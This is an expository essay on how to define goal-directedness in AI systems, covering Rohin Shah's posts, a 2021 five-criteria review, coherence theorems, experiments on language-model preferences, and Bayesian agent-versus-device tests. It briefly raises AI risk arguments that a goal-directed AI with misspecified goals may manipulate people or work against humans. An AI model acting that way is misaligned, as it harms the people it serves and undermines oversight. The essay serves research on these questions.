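# Goal-Directedness in AI Systems and Five Criteria for Defining It

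## What the five criteria are and where they come from

A system is goal-directed when its behaviour aims at some goal. People readily ascribe goal-directedness to one another, and more hesitantly to insects and chess programs. It usually comes in degrees, and it is hard to say exactly what separates a system that pursues a goal from one that merely behaves. For example, a river reaches the sea just as a commuter reaches the office, but hardly anyone would say that the river was trying to get there.

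Cyberneticists and philosophers of biology took up this question in the 1940s and 1950s and looked for the answer in the behaviour patterns of goal-directed systems. The question has returned with artificial intelligence because many arguments for expecting danger from advanced AI assume that the system has goals.

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, illustrates how easily people call a system goal-directed. The robot's program finds anything that appears blue and fires a laser at it. An onlooker would naturally say that the robot is trying to reduce the amount of blue in the world. The essay argues that this is a mistake, because the robot minimises nothing and simply follows its program. Describing the goal more carefully (less of whatever the robot's vision registers as blue, except holograms) would not help. It would only fit a goal to the behaviour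 after the fact, just as a sufficiently crooked curve can always be drawn through a handful of points.

### Shah's four posts

The current debate goes back to four posts that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, published in the winter of 2018–19. In the first, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), he set out what he called the Misspecified Goal argument. According to this argument, a very intelligent AI system will make long-term plans to achieve its goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, it will work against us.

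A reader asked whose argument this was. Shah had looked briefly for a good citation and found none, but he kept meeting people who seemed to believe it. He accepted the argument himself, provided the AI has goals, and he wanted to examine that condition more closely.

Shah's main example is a pair of programs that play tic-tac-toe. One searches through the possible continuations with the minimax algorithm, which picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. The other reads its moves off a giant lookup table. Both play exactly the same games, but Shah found the searching program more "goal-driven" because it would still play perfectly if someone reversed the rules so that three in a row loses, while the lookup table would lose to any half-competent opponent. He then roughly characterised a system as goal-directed if, for some goal, one can predict the system's behaviour in new circumstances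 by working out which behaviour would best achieve that goal.

Shah did not offer this as a definition, and it would not have worked as one because it relies on the word "goal". He wanted "human well-being" to count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" not to count, but he admitted that he knew of no theoretical way to tell such cases apart. He could not define goal-directedness as search either, because a program that searches for actions beginning with A does not seem goal-directed. Many humans do seem goal-directed, although their brains contain no ready-made goal that they consult when they choose what to do.

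Shah also had a deeper doubt. We might say a system is pursuing a goal either because the goal predicts its behaviour accurately or because we know so little about the system that this is the best model we have. For example, people once attributed the complexity of living things to a designer, but the theory of natural selection later let them make much more detailed predictions. Shah thought the Misspecified Goal argument was a lot weaker if we expect a superintelligent machine to pursue goals only because we have no better model of it.

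Intuitions also shift. According to the post, an agent is not itself goal-directed if it shows goal-directed behaviour only because it is looking at some other agent. A reader objected, asking in what sense doing what another agent likes is not a goal. Shah replied that he would no longer call such a system "not goal-directed", though the difference still seemed important to him. His change of mind was reasonable, but both sides were relying only on their intuitions about the word.

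In the last of the four posts, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Shah explained why so few people had raised this point. Writers on AI risk rely on the assumption that a superintelligent system will pursue goals but seldom state it, and readers who do not notice the assumption cannot question it. Shah had made it himself when he entered the field, believing that the problem was to give an AI the right utility function. He still thought superintelligent systems would quite likely be goal-directed by default, because of economic efficiency, though he did not consider this inevitable. He listed designs that might not be goal-directed, including a collection of AI services that each work on a bounded task for a limited time. But nobody can check whether such a design avoids goal-directedness without knowing what goal-directedness is.

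Others in the debate defined the term just as loosely. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, noted that Shah gives no formal definition and wrote that goal-directed behaviour "is basically what you intuitively think it is". Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, took it to mean "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Her wording is good enough for many purposes, but the hard cases depend on two questions it leaves open: which outcomes a system can favour and how consistent it has to be.

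### The 2021 review and its five tests

In *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, Adam Shimi (2020) proposed to "deconfuse" the concept, a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation. Deconfusing a concept means making it clear enough that people can discuss it without accidentally talking nonsense, and it need not produce a perfect formalisation. Shimi began with the phrase "trying to accomplish a goal" and found that having a goal is different from being good at reaching it. He left open the form of an answer, which could be a mathematical formula, a list of examples that everyone accepts, or a list of properties together with the intuitions behind them.

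He also had practical reasons. Someone overseeing an AI during training might want to check how goal-directed it is. An AI that manipulates people probably has to plan towards a goal over a long period, so this check could help catch manipulation.

On 18 January 2021, Shimi published a literature review with Michele Campolo and Joe Collman. They read work by philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers, grouped the recurring intuitions about goal-directedness under five topics, and turned each topic into a test for proposed definitions. They followed a suggestion by Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, to treat intuitions as philosophy's counterpart to experimental data. A definition should agree with the intuitions in simple and obvious cases, and one that contradicts an intuition needs solid support from most of the others. The three authors assumed very little about the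 structure of goal-directedness, only that it has different levels and that some of these may not be comparable with each other.

The five tests, in the short names that have stuck, are these:

1. Restricted goal space. The goal space is the set of things that a definition allows to count as goals. It cannot be the set of all utility functions; it has to be some narrower set of them, or consist of something else, such as concepts that the system itself possesses.
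2. Explainability. A definition should come with a way of explaining systems by their goals. The more goal-directed a system is, the better this explanation should predict its behaviour in comparison with a purely mechanistic one.
3. Generalisation. The more goal-directed a system is, the better it should adapt its behaviour when its environment changes.
4. Far-sightedness. The more goal-directed a system is, the longer the timescale of its goals should be.
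5. Efficiency. The more goal-directed a system is, the faster it should move towards its goal.

The restricted goal space criterion is a simple condition on definitions. The other four criteria are comparative and don't set a threshold for goal-directedness. For instance, a definition does poorly on the generalisation criterion if it ranks one robot as more goal-directed than another that copes better with changed surroundings.

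"Efficiency" names only half of the review's test, which covers competence in general. The review divides competence into ideal accomplishment, which is how far a system can get towards its goal however long it takes, and efficiency, which is how quickly and with how little loss it moves there. In chess, ideal accomplishment would be the ability to win against a range of opponents, and efficiency would show in the number of moves the wins take. The full test asks for efficiency to rise with goal-directedness and for ideal accomplishment to matter only up to a minimum, because observers could never tell what goal a hopelessly incompetent system had. Shah shortened this to "efficient" when he summarised the review for his newsletter.

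Shah's draft of the same summary presented the five criteria as properties that a goal-directed system should have. The authors replied that they had extracted the criteria from the literature to force a discussion of them, and did not hold that every criterion is true or that a definition must satisfy them all. Shah changed the wording. The day after the review came out, Shimi said that he did not fully share all the intuitions, and that a definition could reject some of them and still be fine if it fitted the arguments about AI risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who commented on the review, would have started from those arguments.

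The criteria have uneven support, which affects how far each can be relied on. Generalisation has the broadest support. Psychologists and neuroscientists have contrasted goal-directed with habitual behaviour for more than fifty years, and the authors found nobody who denied that a reasonably competent goal-directed system generalises. Explainability comes mainly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as acting rationally on beliefs and desires. The restricted goal space comes from the argument that Shah's posts started. Far-sightedness appeared almost exclusively in writing on AI safety; neuroscientists will call an animal goal-directed even when it looks no further than the next piece of food.

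The review also drew on a small group of people. Its acknowledgments list six people who gave feedback on the draft, and four of them (Shah, Kosoy, Evan Hubinger and Richard Ngo) had written works that the review discusses. Agreement among such sources is good evidence of what one research community means by "goal-directedness", but weaker evidence that the community has the right concept.

### Basic definitions

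A policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probability of each action, for every situation the system might face. In symbols, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that a system with policy π takes action *a* in situation *s*. If the past matters, *s* includes the history so far. A policy also covers situations that never come up, so two systems can have different policies even if all their observed actions match. Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs are an example, if the situation includes the rules of the game.

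A utility function *U* gives each state of the world, or each whole history, a number for how desirable it is. A function over states depends only on the world at one moment, whereas a function over histories can also depend on how the world got there. The concept is very permissive because any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories.

Expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. If P<sub>π</sub>(*h*) is the probability that policy π leads to history *h*, then

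E<sub>π</sub>[*U*] = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> P<sub>π</sub>(*h*) · *U*(*h*).

A policy that leads to a history worth 10 with probability 3/4 and to a history worth 2 with probability 1/4 has an expected utility of 7.5 + 0.5 = 8. A system maximises expected utility if no other policy available to it has a higher expected utility.

The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" a million times has a short description because a one-line program can print it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. *K* depends on the programming language, but switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object. No program can compute *K* exactly for every object, so practical uses rely on approximations.

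Definitions of goal-directedness fall into two families. Behavioural definitions depend only on what a system does or would do, so any two systems with the same policy must be equally goal-directed under them. Structural definitions depend on what is inside the system, such as a planning process or a stored goal. Suppose someone extended Shah's lookup table to include the right move for every variant of the rules. Under a behavioural definition, the table would be exactly as goal-directed as the program that searches, but under a structural definition the two could differ.

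### Four robots in a corridor

A toy example makes these terms concrete. A corridor has seven cells, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. A robot starts in cell 4, and a charger is in cell 7. At each time step, the robot moves one cell left or right, but if it tries to move into an end wall, it stays where it is. A run ends when the robot reaches the charger.

Four robots take turns in the corridor. The rule-follower and the planner correspond roughly to Shah's lookup table and his searching program.

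| Robot | How it chooses a step | Its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-follower | It always steps right. | Right with probability 1 in every cell, wherever the charger is |
| Planner | It finds out where the charger is, computes the shortest path and takes the next step along it. | Towards the charger with probability 1 |
| Twitcher | It alternates between right and left. | Right on the first step, left on the second, and so on, wherever the charger is |
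| Stumbler | It plans as the planner does, but it steps the wrong way one time in four. | Towards the charger with probability 3/4, away from it with probability 1/4 |

The stumbler's errors are independent of one another: a wrong step makes the next one neither more nor less likely to be wrong.

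## What may count as a goal

The restricted goal space criterion excludes the simplest proposal, which is that a goal can be any utility function and that a system pursues it by maximising its expected value. Shah showed in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that this proposal would give every system a goal, whatever the system does.

### Every system maximises something

The argument has five steps.

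1. Take any system and write down the exact history it produces.
2. Define a utility function that gives this history 1 and every other history 0.
3. No policy can have an expected utility above 1. The system's own policy reaches 1, so the system maximises this function.
4. Nothing in these steps depends on what the system is like, so every system maximises some utility function.
5. Some systems are plainly not goal-directed. Maximising some utility function is therefore not enough to make a system goal-directed.

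The twitcher goes right, left, right, left. A robot in the corridor could produce fifteen different runs of up to four steps. There are sixteen sequences of four steps, but the two that begin with three steps right both end early at the charger, so they produce the same run. A utility function could assign 1 to the twitcher's run and 0 to the other fourteen. The twitcher would then score 1 every time, while the planner, which goes straight to the charger, would score 0.

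Shah's own version scores each step, giving the system 1 if it takes the action that its policy prescribes after the history so far and 0 otherwise. Shah assumed that runs never end. If they can end, a system can score higher by deviating from the rule. The rule-follower would collect three points on its way from cell 4 to the charger, but a robot that first stepped left and then went right four times would collect four. Giving a system no more points after its first deviation fixes this.

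Randomness also limits the construction. A system that maximises expected utility has no reason to randomise unless it rates the options equally. The stumbler may step either way in any cell, so its whole policy is optimal only under a utility function that assigns all histories the same value. But this is still a utility function, and it makes any behaviour optimal.

### What the coherence theorems prove

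Shah was responding to reasoning that he traced to coherence arguments, which hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences harms itself by its own standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to us because they could find and remove any inconsistency that we could spot. This seems to imply that we should model a superintelligent system as an expected utility maximiser. Many people also believe that such maximisers are dangerous, so the mathematics alone seems to give us a reason to worry.

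The best-known theorem behind this is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, from 1944. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are assignments of probabilities to a set of outcomes. The theorem assumes four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, it prefers *A* to *C*.
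- Continuity: if *B* lies between *A* and *C* in its preferences, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
- Independence: if it prefers *A* to *B*, it still prefers *A* when both are mixed in the same proportion with some third lottery.

If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function over outcomes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit. Shah thinks of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Describing an agent's choices between every pair of 500 outcomes takes 124,750 comparisons, but a utility function needs only 500 numbers, which also determine every choice between lotteries over those outcomes.

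The usual argument that an agent should obey the axioms is the money pump. Suppose that someone prefers pizza slice *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. She starts with *A*, pays to exchange it for *C*, pays again for *B* and pays a third time for *A*. She now has her original slice and three fewer pennies. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the online reference site Arbital, calls this a dominated strategy, because she would have done strictly better by keeping her slice and her money.

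This supports transitivity, but the general claim is harder to establish. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that no theorem shows that agents who fail to maximise expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not show this, because it assumes the axioms.

The axioms don't specify what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, the utility function that rewards the twitcher for twitching satisfies all four axioms. Shah pointed out that most of the axioms don't apply in a world without chance because they concern lotteries. The only remaining requirement is a transitive ranking, which can be met by ranking the chosen history first.

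Money pumps don't settle what counts as a goal either. They work only on someone who values the money and who regards what she ends up with as the same as what she started with. Grace imagines an airline that sells a customer a flight to Paris and a flight home, then boasts of having money-pumped him. The customer doesn't mind, because he wanted to visit Paris and come back.

### States and trajectories

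Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, asked what would make observed behaviour incoherent. The axioms apply to preferences at a single moment between outcomes, only one of which can ever happen, but Yudkowsky's argument is about what agents do over time. To connect the two, we must decide whether an outcome is a state of the world or a whole history, which Ngo calls a trajectory.

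Ngo's example is a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. If her preferences are over trajectories, she may simply like round trips, and no behaviour could prove her incoherent. If her preferences are over states, she has wasted $150, provided she could have stayed where she was. Yudkowsky uses this journey as an example of incoherence, so he must have preferences over states in mind, although no coherence theorem requires preferences to be over states.

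The choice makes a large difference in the corridor. If utility depends only on the robot's cell and runs have no fixed last step, then how good it is to be in a cell, including future prospects, doesn't depend on how many steps came before. In cell 3, the twitcher steps right on odd-numbered steps and left on even-numbered ones. Both moves can be optimal only if cells 2 and 4 are equally good. By the same reasoning, cells 1, 3, 5 and 7 must be equally good, and so must cells 2, 4 and 6. The wall connects the two groups, because a twitcher in cell 1 alternates between stepping into cell 2 and staying put. The twitcher's policy is therefore optimal only if all the cells are equally good. The planner's policy is optimal if being at the charger has the highest utility and reaching it sooner is better.

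This result depends on knowing the whole policy. Someone who had only watched the twitcher move back and forth between cells 4 and 5 could still suppose that it liked cell 5 best and cell 4 second best.

Ngo found that restricting goals to states of the world excludes some ordinary goals. Someone may want to write a book so timeless that at least one person reads it every year for a thousand years. There may be no single state of the world that shows whether she succeeded, since the records may be lost or forged. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play all of a great song, and who would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

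Ngo also noticed that nobody ever returns to quite the same state. A traveller comes home older and with new memories, and the axioms allow her to care greatly about the difference. Similarly, if we add a clock to the description of the state, an agent that keeps stepping right and left in a corridor can have a goal again, roughly that of being further right after odd steps and further left after even ones. To get a useful notion of coherence, we have to sort outcomes by the features that people consider important. Ngo concluded that it would be better to speak of goal-directedness and admit that the notion is subjective. He later lost confidence in his two definitions but stood by the post's general argument.

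### Coherence as a pressure

Kosoy agreed with Shah that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behaviour, but she doubted that Yudkowsky had ever said they did. She read him as claiming that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must maximise expected utility. She granted that this claim has very little content without further constraints, and concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions. Shah answered that, whatever Yudkowsky had meant, readers took the stronger claim from his argument.

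Yudkowsky has since objected that Shah's argument does not account for how AI systems come about. He argues that reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will penalize strategies that go in circles, so it will not produce a system that prefers circular trades. That is plausible, but anyone who relies on it to argue that AI is dangerous has to defend it as a prediction about training.

Grace tries to save more of the original argument. She accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour but thinks it can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely. She also points out that a system may look coherent from the outside and yet have internal conflicts. For example, suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the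 couple agrees on where to go.

Her example of an AI system in this position is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership whose extra classes he cannot attend. All of these choices are consistent with some utility function over histories. But if the assistant actually wants the user to have a good membership and keep his money, and weighs these wants differently from one decision to the next, it has a reason to change. Its makers have the same reason to change it, and more coherent competitors may displace it.

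Grace expects such corrections to leave a system close to where it started. A system that trades each red ball for between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is very unlikely to start pursuing one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less, and so pursue its goals more forcefully.

Grace's argument seems right for systems that already have preferences about ordinary things such as money or gym memberships. Shah replied that assuming such preferences already assumes goal-directedness. Grace concedes that coherence arguments may not apply to a creature without anything like preferences, and that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have been under this pressure for hundreds of thousands of years and are still inconsistent in well-known ways.

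### Which restriction?

Several authors have proposed narrower goal spaces. The corridor robots and Shah's examples show where the boundaries fall.

| What may count as a goal | Admits | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Utility functions with a short description | Reaching the charger; alternating right and left | Reproducing a long, irregular history |
| Utility functions stored explicitly in the system | Whatever objective a program consults, even "start with the letter A" | Anything we read into the twitcher; many human goals |
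| Classes of utility functions under which the system's actions matter (Hoagy) | Classes in which every function makes prospects depend on the actions | Indifference, and any class that includes it |
| Rewards for states that differ in what could happen next (Kosoy) | Being at the charger | Having once taken a certain step, if it left no trace |
| Goals built from the system's own concepts (Ngo) | Outcomes, moral rules, even facts about its own thinking | Anything of which the system has no concept |
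| Goals about the world, as against the system's own output | Reaching the charger; human well-being | Twitching; playing a song for its own sake |

Requiring the utility function to be short rules out Shah's construction, because a function that lists every action in a long and irregular history is about as long as the history itself. It doesn't rule out the twitcher, whose behaviour takes only a few words to describe. It also counts against human well-being as a goal, because well-being is complicated. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests a related test, which is whether the utility function is a better model of the system than a mechanical one.

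Shah expected that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, since a function that someone can write into a program has to be fairly simple. This structural condition is reasonable as a sufficient condition, but it cannot be a necessary one if humans have goals, because humans do not explicitly represent a utility function.

Hoagy, a writer on LessWrong, proposed his condition to determine when calling something a utility maximiser constrains what it will do. The system's available actions must systematically change the expected utility it can reach, for every utility function in the class under consideration. The 2021 review interpreted this to mean that a goal-directed system works to bring about high utility and does not simply have it from the start. That reading would also exclude the planner in the corridor, which has its best result within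 reach from the start. The condition works well for ruling out indifference, but it doesn't specify which class of utility functions to consider.

Kosoy's instrumental reward functions are the most precise of the proposals. They depend on the state of the environment, and two states count as different only if some course of action would lead to different probabilities of later observations. The agent need not see its reward immediately, as long as it could estimate it by some experiment. In the corridor, past twitches leave no trace except the robot's position, so the definition rules out a reward for the twitching itself. It also excludes the timeless book if no trace of its earlier readers remains, which is the drawback Ngo identified.

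Ngo's later proposal avoids this drawback by replacing utility functions over states with goals about anything the agent has concepts for. This describes people well, but applying it to a trained system requires finding the system's concepts, and no general method for doing so exists. The 2021 review cited some encouraging work by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose algorithm infers goals written in a planning language, as logical statements about objects and their relations. It did better than a standard method of inferring rewards from behaviour, and its inferences resembled those of human observers. However, the experimenters had supplied the language, so the algorithm did not have to discover any concepts.

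The last row of the table comes closest to Shah's intuition about the letter A, and it excludes the twitcher. But the musician's goal concerns his own output, and it would be odd to deny that he has a goal. None of these restrictions captures the intuitions unless someone decides which features of the world or the system matter.

### Do language models have preferences?

In recent experiments on large language models, the experimenters make the same decision when they choose the outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question with the descriptions in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the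 model would choose one outcome over the other.

To these probabilities they fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome *x* as a random quantity with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the language model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1/2, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

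The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the lotteries' expected utilities. Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates and found that the preferences of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When asked directly whether it prefers one country's people to another's, the same model may answer no.

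These results are still informative despite Shah's construction, because the outcomes were fixed in advance and came up in many different pairs, so the models could have failed the test. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that they can never pass it perfectly, because a system that predicts the next word is bound to have some intransitive preferences when prompted to choose between actions. Rare cycles are compatible with this argument.

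A more practical worry is that the answers depend on things that should not matter. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) covers choices between earlier and later rewards in 30 models. Some models chose the same reward in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when the two options swapped places. Reframing the scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and others' hardly at all. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which makes a habit of answering "A" look like indifference. This keeps the habit from distorting the ranking but hides how little some of the answers depended on the outcomes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes coherence about economic content from invariance to economically irrelevant features. The models largely showed such coherence when choosing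 between investment portfolios.

Forced choice also doesn't allow an answer of no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore included a version of its experiments with two more answers, one for equal preference and one for "depends" or "cannot decide".

Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, which a model reports when asked. To test whether models act on these preferences, they used open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time, but naming a painting is still stating a preference rather than acting on it.

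Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect their work. They first repeated the measurement with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held out of the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models judged the texts in pairs without seeing what was at stake.

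The texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for these texts. Texts written under plain instructions to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement.

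The imaginary sponsor's plans evidently affected the models' writing. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, their texts won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause, although this effect may come from training against harmful requests. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and they had the models write only short texts. A system that works for days on one project might behave differently.

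For the models the experimenters did test, having a preference ranking was not the same as having a goal. The ranking was transitive and predicted new choices of the same kind very well, which is all that a utility function over outcomes has to do. A goal in Shah's sense should also let us predict what the system does in new circumstances, but the ranking did not help the experimenters predict how well a model would write.

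## When a goal explains behaviour best

A utility function can fit a system's choices yet predict little else about the system. The second criterion, explainability, therefore compares how well a goal explains the system's behaviour with how well an account of its mechanism does.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to the system's physical makeup. In the design stance, we assume that each part has a function and performs it, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. In the intentional stance, we ask only what the system believes and wants, and what it would be rational for it to do given those beliefs and desires.

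All three ways of predicting behaviour work on the planner in the corridor. A physicist could in principle calculate the robot's next move from the currents in its circuits. An engineer who knows that it contains a routine for finding shortest paths could work through the routine by hand. A visitor who knows nothing about robots can predict the move by supposing that the robot wants to reach the charger and knows where it is. The visitor's prediction takes the least work, and it would stay the same if someone rebuilt the robot from different parts.

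Dennett thought we should move from the physical stance to the design stance, or from there to the intentional stance, only if doing so makes our predictions more accurate or easier to make. The intentional stance nearly always helps with people, because nobody can predict a conversation from the state of someone's neurons. He also held that any system we can predict well from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires, whatever happens inside it, and that even a thermostat barely qualifies as such a system.

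In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark defined goal-oriented behaviour more briefly, as behaviour "more easily explained via its effects than via its cause". His example is a football player who scores the winning goal. The kick and Newton's laws are the easiest explanation of the ball's flight, but the player's movements are easier to explain by her wanting her team to score than by the atoms in her leg.

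Requiring the goal to be the better explanation answers Shah's argument that every system maximises some utility function, because a utility function made to fit one long, irregular history is no shorter than a plain record of that history and predicts nothing more. The twitcher met the requirement for a short utility function, but it also fails this test, because "It alternates between right and left" already describes everything it does, and adding that it wants to alternate only makes the description longer.

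The strength of the rival explanation depends on what the observer knows. Shah, who doubted that explainability is very relevant to AI risk, expected engineers to predict more about the systems they build than they could from a goal alone.

People's readiness to attribute goals to a system is a poor guide to whether goals best explain its behaviour. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist by looking for keywords in what users typed and rephrasing their sentences as replies. Users quickly became emotionally attached to it, and Weizenbaum wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Yet a list of ELIZA's rephrasing rules would have predicted its replies far better than any theory about its goals. People don't always make this mistake. When Serena Marchesi and colleagues asked participants to explain the actions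 of a humanoid robot, they slightly favoured mechanical explanations.

### What makes an explanation better

Dennett never specified how to measure whether one explanation is better than another. One explanation can be more accurate than another, rule out more alternatives, be shorter or be easier to use, and these virtues often conflict.

Even accuracy can be measured in several ways. The twitcher's positions after each step are 5, 4, 5, 4. A forecast that it will stay in cell 4 is right half the time. A forecast of 4, 5, 4, 5 is wrong every time, but it reproduces the pattern of movement exactly, one step late. The first forecast is better if we count correct positions, but much worse if we care about the pattern.

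Goals add a further complication because a system can pursue a goal and fail. Suppose a mouse goes for the cheese in a mousetrap and dies. If we compare its behaviour with the best possible way of getting cheese, the hypothesis that it wanted cheese fits poorly, since a live mouse could have eaten a lot more. If we instead measure how much cheese the mouse got, that hypothesis fits better, but the hypothesis that it wanted to be in the trap fits better still. To rule out this absurd goal, we have to include the mouse's beliefs in the explanation, which leaves us with many more combinations of beliefs and desires to choose from.

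An explanation that allows any behaviour is never wrong, but it is useless for predicting which behaviour will occur. A robot that is indifferent between all the cells could produce any of the fifteen runs of up to four steps. If all are equally likely, each has a probability of less than 7 per cent. The hypothesis that the robot takes the shortest path to the charger assigns all the probability to one run, so it gains much more support when that run occurs.

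How simple an explanation is depends on the language used to state it. "It wants to reach the charger" is short only because English has a word for chargers. In a language that could describe only shapes and voltages, "it always steps right" might be far shorter. A short, accurate explanation may also be impossible to use. The laws of physics fit on a few pages and fully account for the planner's behaviour, but nobody could calculate its route from them.

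No general principle settles all these choices. But if we give shorter explanations a higher prior probability, we can use Bayes' rule to work out how much more accurate a longer explanation must be for us to prefer it.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability, for a given observer, that a system is an agent. It leaves out the design stance and compares two classes of hypotheses, devices and agents. A device is a rule that gives a probability for each possible output, based on the inputs and outputs so far. An agent has a utility function and an error rate ε. It takes one of the best actions for its utility function with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε.

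The calculation has four steps.

1. Give each device *d* a weight *w<sub>d</sub>* and each utility function *u* a weight *w<sub>u</sub>*, so that the weights in each class add up to 1.
2. For each hypothesis, calculate the probability of the observed outputs *y* given the inputs *x*. For agents, average over the possible error rates.
3. Take the weighted average within each class:
 *M*<sub>device</sub> = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *w<sub>d</sub>* · P(*y* | *x*, *d*) and *M*<sub>agent</sub> = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *w<sub>u</sub>* · P(*y* | *x*, *u*).
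4. Treat the two classes as equally likely beforehand and apply Bayes' rule:
 P(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>).

Orseau and colleagues proposed weighting hypotheses by a simplicity prior, which gives a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to describe a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. Each extra bit halves the weight, so to match a shorter explanation, a longer one has to make the observations twice as probable for every bit it adds.

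In the corridor, let the device hypothesis be "always step right" and the agent hypothesis be "get to the charger", and suppose they take 10 and 12 bits to describe. With the charger in cell 7, both predict three steps right with certainty, so the evidence favours neither and their relative probability depends only on the prior. The device hypothesis is two bits shorter, which makes it four times as probable as the agent hypothesis, or 80 per cent to 20. A hundred more runs of the same kind would not change this.

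Now someone moves the charger to cell 1 and starts the robot in cell 4 again. If neither hypothesis allows for errors, a single step to the left rules out the device hypothesis. If both allow one error in ten steps, each step left is nine times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis. Three such steps multiply the odds by 729, so an observer who began at four to one in favour of the device ends at about 182 to one in favour of the agent.

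But another device, "step towards whichever side the charger is on", matches the planner wherever the charger is, so moving the charger can't distinguish them. The choice between them again depends on the prior. Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" both fit its behaviour and are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues contrast it with the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves, which plays well even without any search. The mechanical description of that part is mostly an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

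The simplicity prior has a technical weakness. A general device language can express a program that reads a utility function and works out the best actions, so any agent can be rewritten as a device by attaching this program. If the program takes *c* bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2<sup>*c*</sup> to 1, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues considered a prior that also penalises devices for computing time. This creates the opposite problem, because the prior does not penalise agents for the time their planning takes, and almost everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggested doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function.

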